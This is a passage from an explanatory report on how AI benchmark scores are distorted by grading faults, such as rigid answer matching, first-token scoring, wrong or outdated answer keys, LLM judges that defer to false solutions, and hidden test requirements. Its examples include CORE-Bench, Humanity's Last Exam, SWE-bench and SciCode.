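Removing the grading fault explains only part of that fall, because picking an answer from a list is also easier than producing one. Epstein says his data can't separate the two effects. A simple program that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have accepted 25 of the 107 answers, which gives a rough minimum for how many were rejected only for their wording. Most of the others were paraphrases that a person would have to judge. A clinician could have measured the fault directly by marking the 107 stored answers.

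Some of the errors were real. On one converted question, 13 of the 28 models in the latest release chose "no exception applies" although the rule in their prompt said "unless there are exceptional circumstances".

### CORE-Bench: two changes, two gains

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% because of both corrected grading and a new scaffold. Anthropic doesn't give an intermediate score, but the benchmark's team does in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has the same figures with decimals. The task counts below follow from those percentages.

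| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the team's own | Original | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Original | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

The new scaffold added about 36 points, two-thirds of the improvement, and the corrected grading added about 18.

To allow for small numerical differences, the team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should fall. But when a task gives exactly the same number every time, the interval shrinks to a single point, and any rounding puts an answer outside it. That would explain why the grader rejected 96.12 when the stored value was 96.124991…. Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking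 them, and removed a ninth because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

The published counts don't add up. Opus 4.5 failed ten tasks under the original grading, and subtracting nine leaves one, but the post reports two remaining failures. Perhaps one of the nine had already passed. The discrepancy amounts to about two points.

Neither gain may carry over to other models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code than with the team's scaffold, 42% against 51%, and the team isn't sure why the newer model benefited so much. The grading errors also mattered less when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored about 20% and few got far enough to reach a correct answer in a way nobody had anticipated. The sources don't give the 42% run's score under the corrected grading, so the 18-point gain applies only to the Claude Code run.

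### Multiple choice without reading the answer

Many multiple-choice tests are scored without looking at what the model writes, so they may not avoid these problems even though the answer is a single letter.

Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In first-token scoring, a program looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. The method is fast and takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it as the default in standard testing software.

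The program ignores every token except the letters, so it returns an answer even when the model was about to say something else. If the most likely reply starts with "Sure" or with a refusal, the program is choosing among letters the model was less likely to write. The program can also misread the answer when the most likely first token is a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "A possible answer could be C", which the method reads as A.

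Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with written ones for six models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two disagreed on 66% of opinion-survey questions, partly because the model often refused to answer. On MMLU, they disagreed 51% of the time, and the model scored 41.0% using its written answers and 34.9% using its first tokens. First-token scoring can also overstate a model's score. This model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer to each.

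Newer models have the same problem. Verma scored a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 MMLU questions. It got 75% to 77% with three compatible methods, but only 21% when the program read letter probabilities at the start of a chat-style reply, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. In a follow-up, the gap was 13 points for a Llama 3.1 model and under 2 for a Mistral model, so there is no standard correction.

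### Does the model prefer one letter?

The choice of method matters most when the result is a claim about bias. Wang and colleagues showed a larger Llama 2 model an example of the answer format that happened to end in "Answer: C". Scored by first token, the model then chose C about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread much more evenly. Someone who scored only the first tokens would have reported a strong preference for C that was mostly absent from the written answers. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, the first-token share of C was 32%.

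Some models favour one answer letter. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked a small Phi-3 model what type of energy a radiator gives off. They put the right answer, heat, in each of the four positions in turn, and the model chose A every time. On a test with one fixed order, the model would get this question right only if "heat" was option A.

Ok and colleagues measured this in 41 models, mainly by first token. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. A model that sticks to the same option, right or wrong, then picks every letter equally often, and only questions on which it switches options can make the letters uneven. This gives an exact identity:

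unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions and always picks A on them, which gives a skew of 0.433. Another flips on 60% but picks A only half the time on them, with the rest split evenly, which gives a skew of 0.144. Multiplying flip rate by skew gives 0.087 for both models. Used as a single bias score, this product would hide the fact that the first model flips rarely but always to A, while the second flips often but favors A only slightly.

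A wrong answer key can't create the pattern, because neither factor depends on the key. Both factors depend on how the program read the answers, so it's worth also computing them from written answers before saying that a model is biased toward one letter.

Some biases remain when the scoring method changes. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models favored popular wrong options. The pattern was almost the same when the scorer used the probability of the whole answer instead of a single letter, though accuracy changed by 2 or 3 points. That makes a reading error less likely, but both methods use probabilities rather than the text the model writes.

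### Reading the written answer instead

The obvious remedy is to let the model write a reply and take its answer from the text. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first tokens to changes in the question, except for a model whose first tokens and written answers already agreed. But written answers bring back the problem of extracting the model's choice from its reply. When Wang and colleagues tested ways of sorting replies to survey questions, simple text matching was right 55% of the time, and a model they had trained to do this was right 99% of the time.

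Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, replaced the letter on every option with a dash, asked for the full text of the answer, and matched the reply to the most similar option. The variance in accuracy across different option orders fell to about a third of its former level, and average accuracy dropped slightly. However, this method can count a reply as the nearest option even if the reply doesn't correspond to any of them.

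An easier repair is to start the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:", so that a letter naturally comes next. Cappelletti and colleagues found that this raised Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU from 34% to 72%. Most of the other models gained a few points or less, and an older Gemma model fell from 78% to 64% on a test of moral decisions. Because the added words change the prompt, this is a new experiment rather than a re-scoring of the old one.

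*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a check that needs no answer key, which is to add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers. If the total is below one half, the model will probably write something other than a permitted answer. In the paper's main test, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the quoted question. The scoring program still produced forecasts from the tiny probabilities left for the numbers, but those forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right.

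A low total is a warning, but the score may still be useful. On a set of trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet comparing one with the other separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones quite well. A score can also pass this check and still be poor. After Guo and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, the numbers had nearly all of the probability, but the forecasts had a slightly larger average squared error than always saying 50%.

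### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They reported that the share of the code GPT-4 generated that ran as written had dropped from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at recognising prime numbers from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

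Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that neither result showed a loss of ability. The June version had started wrapping its code in triple backquotes, which a chat window displays as a code block. The test tried to run the whole reply, including the backquotes, so it failed even when the code was correct.

The prime-number test had a different flaw. The grader read the answers correctly, but every number in the test was prime, so a model that always says "prime" scores 100% and one that always says "not prime" scores 0%. GPT-4's usual answer had changed from "prime" to "not prime", and the test could not distinguish that change from a loss of skill.

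Most of the original drop came from the choice of numbers, as the critics said, but some of it was a real change in the model. When Chen and his colleagues later added numbers that aren't prime, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%.

### When the format is part of the task

If the prompt states a format and something downstream depends on it, a grader should still mark an answer in the wrong format as a failure. When developers fed GPT-4's replies straight into another program in 2023, the backquotes around the code broke working software, even though the code itself was good.

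The objection is much weaker when the format exists only for the grader's convenience, or when the prompt never mentions it. It also doesn't justify a claim about a different ability. Qwen3 often didn't finish with an "Answer:" line as told, which is a real failure to follow instructions, but the 18.55% figure doesn't measure how well it does maths.

The solution is to report correctness and format compliance separately. Suppose people check 100 outputs and find the following:

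| | Requested format | Other format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The model is correct 90% of the time and follows the format 74% of the time. A strict grader would report only the 70% of answers that are correct and follow the format. That is the right number for users who need both, but it can't be calculated from the other two, which allow anything from 64% to 74%. An evaluation for these users should therefore report all three.

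The scorer also has to decide how to count replies with no readable answer. Epstein counts them separately and leaves them out of the accuracy figure. This choice hardly matters in his data. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 82.2% to 81.0%. But one Qwen model returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and he dropped it from the ranking because any score would have rested on a biased subset of the questions. Leaving out unreadable replies raises a model's accuracy if they occur mostly on hard questions, so it is safer to report accuracy both with them left out and with them counted as wrong.

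## Check whether the reference answer is right and current

If the grader has read an answer correctly and a sensible comparison still rejects it, the next thing to check is the reference answer. It may have been wrong from the start, it may be one of several answers an expert could defend, or it may have been right once and gone out of date. These problems look the same in a table of scores, but you can usually tell them apart by reading the answers that were scored.

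| The key is | What the models' answers tend to look like | What else could cause this |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Strong models settle on the same other answer, while weak ones scatter | A good trick question, or a misconception that the models share |
| One of several defensible answers | Answers divide between two or three options, across models or across runs of one model, and experts divide too | A model that is guessing between two options |
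| Out of date | Older models match the key, and newer ones agree on something else | Newer models that have lost some knowledge |

Because each pattern has other possible causes, it only tells an evaluator where to look.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answer keys are an old problem in popular tests, and newer, harder tests have them too. In 2024 Gema and colleagues released MMLU-Redux, a set of re-checked MMLU questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a newer test with 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that 29% of the answers (± 3.7 points, a 95% interval) conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent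 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule can be used after it is opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so an ampoule should be used immediately. FutureHouse adds that AI research tools often give the same wrong answer as the key, apparently because of a misleading slide deck, so a model can be marked correct for repeating the error.

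The way the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built HLE encouraged such faults. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models failed. An easy question with a wrong key passes that filter just as a hard question with a right key does. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000, which went on to human review. Suppose that 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and that the models' answers never matched a wrong key. All 2,100 of those attempts would pass the filter and make up 16% of the questions sent to human review.

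Human reviewers were supposed to improve the questions, but FutureHouse reports that the instructions did not require them to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The makers have replied with their own estimates. They put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set, based on two audits of 200 questions each. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. That figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss something important, such as a decades-old paper that settles the question. They also say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't verify from the literature.

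The point about lone reviewers is fair and probably explains part of the gap between 18% and 29%. The point about contributors' experiments is weaker, since the same article describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If the evidence for a reference answer exists only in one contributor's laboratory, a model that gives the best-supported published answer will be marked wrong.

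More reviewers remove some errors and leave others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label that a person assigns as a measurement:

label = true answer + item error + annotator error + momentary error

Annotator error comes from lasting differences between people, such as expertise, and momentary error comes from things like fatigue. A panel can average both out. Item error comes from the question itself, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone, so enlarging the panel doesn't remove it. Chew and colleagues extend the model to subjective tasks, such as spotting hate speech, where the true answer may differ between annotators. In those tasks, a majority vote identifies the more common answer, but the minority may not have made a mistake.

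### What changed when the keys did

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba and tested one of its Qwen models alongside competing models. Domain experts, with help from several AI models, accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. The results below are for text-only questions, and "edited" means that the question or its key changed.

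| Accuracy | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The overall ranking barely changed, but GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the edited questions. Wrong answer keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28.

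The gains may be somewhat overstated. A question that several strong models all failed could trigger a new expert review, and the models' answers were part of the evidence for repairs. A wrong key that the models happened to match would have attracted less attention, so the process was better at finding errors that lowered the models' scores than errors that raised them. Experts made the final decisions, which should limit this effect.

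*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) relabelled MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations, and had physicians work out the answers to 50 disputed cases. The new labels matched the physicians' answers substantially more often than the original labels did. Scoring against the original labels had understated what leading models could do.

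A model's confidence can also help show whether the fault is in the question's wording or the answer key. The model sees the question but not the key, so bad wording can lower its confidence but a wrong key can't. When Zhai and colleagues fixed faulty wording, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by about 2 to 11 points. A confident answer that is marked wrong every time therefore suggests a wrong key more than bad wording, though models are also often confident and wrong.

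### More than one defensible answer

Some of HLE-Verified's corrections are beyond dispute. In one geometry question, the formula in the original answer key gave wrong values when reviewers worked it out for small cases. Another correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is more debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips carry out the two calculations in slightly different ways. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm.

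Zhai and colleagues classify the original answer as incorrect. But an engineer who ran the system might well measure a rate just below 1, so the fault may be that the question doesn't say whether it is about theory or practice. Two strong models could give different answers here without either lacking knowledge.

Reviewers can settle whether an answer key is right more often in some fields than in others. Among the HLE questions that did not pass the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the maths keys and 38% of the biology and medicine keys to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the keys as uncertain, partly because, as a matter of policy, they didn't try to repair questions in fields where correctness is hard to establish.

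A key can also be right for one form of a question but too narrow for another. "Which of these four drugs would you give?" may have one right answer, while "Which drug would you give?" may have several. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) treated the original key as insufficient for grading open-ended versions of exam questions, and used an LLM judge that was expected to apply its own medical knowledge. To check the judge, six medical experts marked 200 answers each.

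Sometimes no answer is defensible because part of the question is missing. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from four common medical question sets. One question referred to "the summary above", but there was no summary. A model that matches the reference answer on a question like that has probably guessed or seen the question before.

### Keys that have gone out of date

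SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, includes a question about which country has the largest population. Its reference answer is China, but the correct answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated reference answers in five widely used sets of factual questions. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the reference answers.

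| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those with an outdated key | Outdated keys as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The paper's headline figures, 24% to 64%, cover only the time-sensitive questions. The last column, which is the product of the two before it, matters more for an overall score. These figures are rough because the web search found the right answer only about 90% of the time in a manual check. Some reference answers labeled outdated may therefore still be correct.

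Jiang and colleagues then counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong. For GPT-4o mini, this happened on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the question set. Across all the questions in a set, this lowers the score by at most about 4.5 points (on TruthfulQA).

Even that may be an overestimate. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini lost marks in this way on 24.06% of the time-sensitive questions, and the keys were outdated on 24.19%. If both figures are right, the model gave the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed. But it gave the current answer to only 37% of all the time-sensitive questions, so it would have been right on only about one in six of those whose answers had not changed. It seems more likely that some of the comparisons between answers were wrong.

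BoolQ raises a different problem because each question comes with a passage. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the answer keys, by 2.7 points. With the passage, they matched the keys more often, by 12.2 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the old passages lead models to give obsolete answers. But if the task is to answer from the passage, the old answer is still correct, and updating the key to match current facts would introduce an error.

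### Medicine, where official guidance changes

Medical answer keys go out of date when a professional body revises its guidance. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a T2aN2bM0 cancer, which is stage IIIB under an updated grouping. Scoring with a key from before the update could mark a model's answer wrong even though it follows the current rule.

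In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of older and newer clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1% and a wrong option 2.9%. If the answer key had still held the superseded recommendations, the same answers would have scored 15% instead of 71%. Language models wrote and checked these questions, so some of the keyed answers may be wrong.

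An outdated answer key can also inflate a model's score. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) took 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed and scored eight models against both the old and the latest answers. The models scored higher against the old answers. An evaluator who finds outdated keys therefore can't assume that correcting them will raise the models' scores.

Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy on current guidance fell gradually the more recent the guideline was, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff, perhaps because newer guidance appears less often in training data. So a newer model may give the new answer on some changed questions and the old answer on others.

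*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) provides one way to sort these cases. It asks a model for a recommendation under three conditions: with only the clinical topic, with the topic and the earlier recommendation, and with both plus evidence from the updated guideline. If the model gives the old answer with only the topic but the new answer with the evidence, its knowledge was probably out of date. If it gives the new answer from the topic alone and is still marked wrong, the reference answer is out of date.

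### Progress that looks like forgetting

Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the correct answers to 40 of them have changed since someone wrote the key. An older model gets 288 of the other 360 right and gives the old answer to all 40. A newer model gets 306 of the 360 right and gives the new answer to all 40.

With the old key:

- older model: (288 + 40) / 400 = 82%
- newer model: 306 / 400 = 76.5%

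With the current key:

- older model: 288 / 400 = 72%
- newer model: (306 + 40) / 400 = 86.5%

The newer model scores 5.5 points worse than its predecessor under the old answer key but 14.5 points better under the current one. More runs wouldn't correct the old key's result. Someone reading through the failures would see the newer model consistently marked wrong on the same 40 facts, all of which its predecessor got right, and might well conclude that training had damaged its recall.

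Fewer than 40 changed answers would also reverse the ranking. The newer model leads by 18 on the unchanged questions, and the old key reduces that lead by one for each changed answer. The ranking therefore reverses once more than 18 answers have changed, which is about 5% of the test.

### An LLM judge usually defers to the key

Using a language model as the grader doesn't fix a wrong key, because evaluators usually tell the grader to trust the key. Under HLE's instructions, the judge must not solve the question or argue for a different answer, and only checks whether the model's answer matches the key. This makes sense when the key is right, because it stops the judge from overruling an expert with its own mistake, but any error in the key carries through to the score.

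*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. Five newer models then marked the same answers once without a solution, once with the correct solution and once with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five models, made the false solutions by applying a simple change to the correct answer, such as flipping a sign, doubling a number or shifting it by a factor of ten.

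| Average gap from the human mark, as a share of the marks available | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every judge did worse when given a false solution than when given none. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked fully correct. Such unanimous failures were rare, but on the 652 answers that the humans gave full marks, the judges withheld between about 29% and 60% of the marks on average.

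The judges were partly following their instructions, which were to compare each answer with the supplied solution and be strict, although they could give credit for a clearly correct alternative method. They also had to give a mark without writing out any reasoning first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models can't recognise a false solution. Their much smaller errors when they had no solution suggest that they could often tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the false solution overrode that judgement.

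Having one judge mark each answer twice, with and without the key, and then reading the cases where the verdicts differ is a better check on the key than agreement between judges. The marks given without the key shouldn't simply replace the others, because on 13 questions all five judges, working without a solution, gave full marks to an answer that the humans had given zero. When the judges had the correct solution, this happened on only two questions.

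### What each repair does to earlier scores

An evaluator who knows that a key is faulty can repair the test in several ways. Each affects comparisons with earlier results differently, as the two models from the worked example show.

| Repair | Older model | Newer model | Comparison with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76.5% | Still possible, but it penalises current knowledge |
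| Update the key | 72% | 86.5% | Requires re-scoring the older model's stored outputs |
| Accept the old and new answers | 82% | 86.5% | Also requires re-scoring, and the test no longer detects outdated knowledge |
| Drop the 40 questions | 80% | 85% | Requires the older model's marks for each question, and the test no longer covers facts that have changed |
| Put a date in the question | Unknown | Unknown | Requires running both models again |

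If the answer key was wrong from the start, updating it is clearly best, because nobody has a reason to preserve the old score. If nobody can establish the right answer, the question can stay in the dataset labeled as uncertain, like 689 questions in HLE, and evaluators can report scores with and without such questions.

Accepting several answers suits questions on which experts disagree, but it makes lucky guesses more common. On a four-option question, accepting two options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. Rewriting the question avoids this but requires running the model again.

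When an answer key is outdated, the current key is the right one for choosing a model to use today. It is unfair for judging how good the older model was at the time, because that model's 40 old answers may have been correct when it gave them. A fairer way to judge past performance is to mark each run against the answers that were correct on the day of the run. In the example, this gives 82% and 86.5%, the same scores as accepting both old and new answers, but it would also mark a new model wrong for repeating an old fact.

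Putting a date in the question ("Which country had the most people in 2020?") keeps the reference answer from going out of date, but it can turn a test of current knowledge into a test of history. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to that of the older guideline, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. A low score on a dated question may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model knows today's answer.

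Whichever repair they choose, evaluators need to publish the version of the answer key alongside the score. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original HLE and 43.3% on the revised one, so a reader who missed the change of version could think the model had improved by about ten points when it hadn't changed. Publishing the version will matter more with HLE-Rolling, a planned edition that will be updated regularly.

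## Check whether the grader demands what the task asked

A grader can read an answer correctly, compare it with a sound key and still fail it for missing a hidden requirement, meaning one that isn't in the prompt. In the Terminal-Bench tasks described earlier, the hidden requirement was where to save a script. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description.

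A requirement can be clear without being stated. Someone who asks for a bug fix rarely adds that the rest of the program should keep working, but a grader can fairly test for that. A requirement counts as hidden only if a competent person with the same prompt and files couldn't have known about it.

Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, because this proves that the task is solvable. The task may still be unfair, since whoever wrote the reference solution may have known what the tests would check. A second, different solution is a better check of fairness. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for a coding benchmark built by the company Cognition. Each task's author tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the grading is too rigid.

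### Tests borrowed from software projects

Two of the best-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, take their tasks from the history of real software. Typically, a user reported a problem, and a developer submitted a change that fixed it, along with some tests. The benchmark gives a model the problem description and the old code, then runs the developer's tests on whatever the model writes. The developer wrote those tests to check one particular change, so they can depend on details specific to it.

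OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make the tool's diagrams show type hints. The developer's fix happened to include a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. It calls tests wide if they check behaviour that the description left out. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three problems, but the prompt describes only one of them and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

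OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. After the first audit, it recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covers the second audit.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged after reading prompts, tests and model attempts |
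| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents plus a researcher, and separately five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The two audits found flaws in a larger share of the newer benchmark than of the older one. Their headline figures, 59.4% for the older and roughly 30% for the newer, suggest the opposite because they have different denominators. Neither audit reviewed the remaining tasks in depth, so both shares of the whole benchmark probably understate the problem. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed.

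Of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide ones and 7 had other faults. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three experts had checked every task to remove this kind of problem. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

Some models passed tasks with hidden requirements, which is a separate problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A pass on such a task is evidence that the model has memorized details of the project. Two models of equal skill could get different scores because one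 was trained on more of Django's release notes.

How an audit picks its tasks also limits which faults it can find. The first audit began with tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it had little chance of finding tests that pass bad code. In the second, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, took 100 tasks at random and found many tests that barely checked the required functionality. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. A random sample better shows whether a benchmark's errors mostly raise or lower scores.

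A few tests contradict the prompt, like the threshold fault in METR's tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task that asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two. In another task, from the outside audit, the project's original code treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the old tests, so correct code fails.

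SWE-Bench Pro tries to prevent hidden requirements by adding a list of requirements to each prompt. According to the outside audit, these lists often include details of the reference solution that no test checks, so a model that ignores half the list may score just as well.

### Conventions the prompt left open

Hidden requirements are harder to spot in scientific code, because only a specialist can see that a second answer is also right. SciCode is a benchmark of research problems in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and materials science. Each problem has several steps, and for each step the model writes a function that must reproduce stored numerical results. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited all 65 problems in the benchmark's test set and found 263 faults, 192 of which could make the grader reject a correct solution. They judged that someone without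 the relevant physics or mathematics would miss 78% of those 192.

The largest group of faults, 77 in all, came from conventions that the prompt didn't specify. One step requires a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. The standard method works through the matrix column by column, and at the last column there is nothing left to eliminate. A programmer can stop there or apply the operation once more, which flips the sign of Q's last column and of one entry in R. Both versions give the same product, but the grader accepted only the second.

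Other tests required a particular sequence of random numbers, or agreement to about one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve and much stricter than the requirements behind the rounding faults in CORE-Bench. The grader's software can also impose a requirement. Every step of one problem loads a plotting library that was missing from the older of the two setups Hu and colleagues used for grading, so every step failed in that setup regardless of the model's code.

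After the repairs, the accuracy of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on single steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems, which count as correct only if every step passes. But Hu and colleagues had changed the prompts as well as the grading. To separate the two effects, they used the new tests and keys to regrade the code that models had written for the old prompts.

| Steps passed, out of 287 | Old prompts, old grading | Old prompts, new grading | New prompts, new grading |
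|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

The middle column uses the same code as the first, so the difference between them is due to grading alone. That difference makes up 20% to 35% of each model's total gain. This share somewhat understates the effect of grading, because the repairs changed how 16 of the functions are called, and old code for those steps could fail for that reason alone. The rest of the gain appeared only when the models ran again with the new prompts. Hu and colleagues can't separate the effect of the clearer wording from chance differences between runs, though chance is unlikely to add 73 or more steps for all four models.

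So most of the recovery came from telling models what the grader required. One explanation is that the models could already do the science but had chosen other conventions. Another is that the added text also made some problems easier. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs, and their examples support this. But they did all the reviewing themselves, and an outside specialist might consider some of the additions hints.

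The all-or-nothing rule for whole problems magnifies these faults. If a problem has five steps and the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, independently of each other, a model that gets every step right will pass only 0.9⁵ = 59% of such problems. The re-marking increased the steps credited to a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash by less than a quarter, from 130 to 160, but increased the whole problems credited to it from 6 to 19.

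The ranking also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first place on whole problems to sixth. It had led by only one problem in a single run, solving 17 of 64 against 16 for the next model, so it's doubtful whether it was ever ahead.

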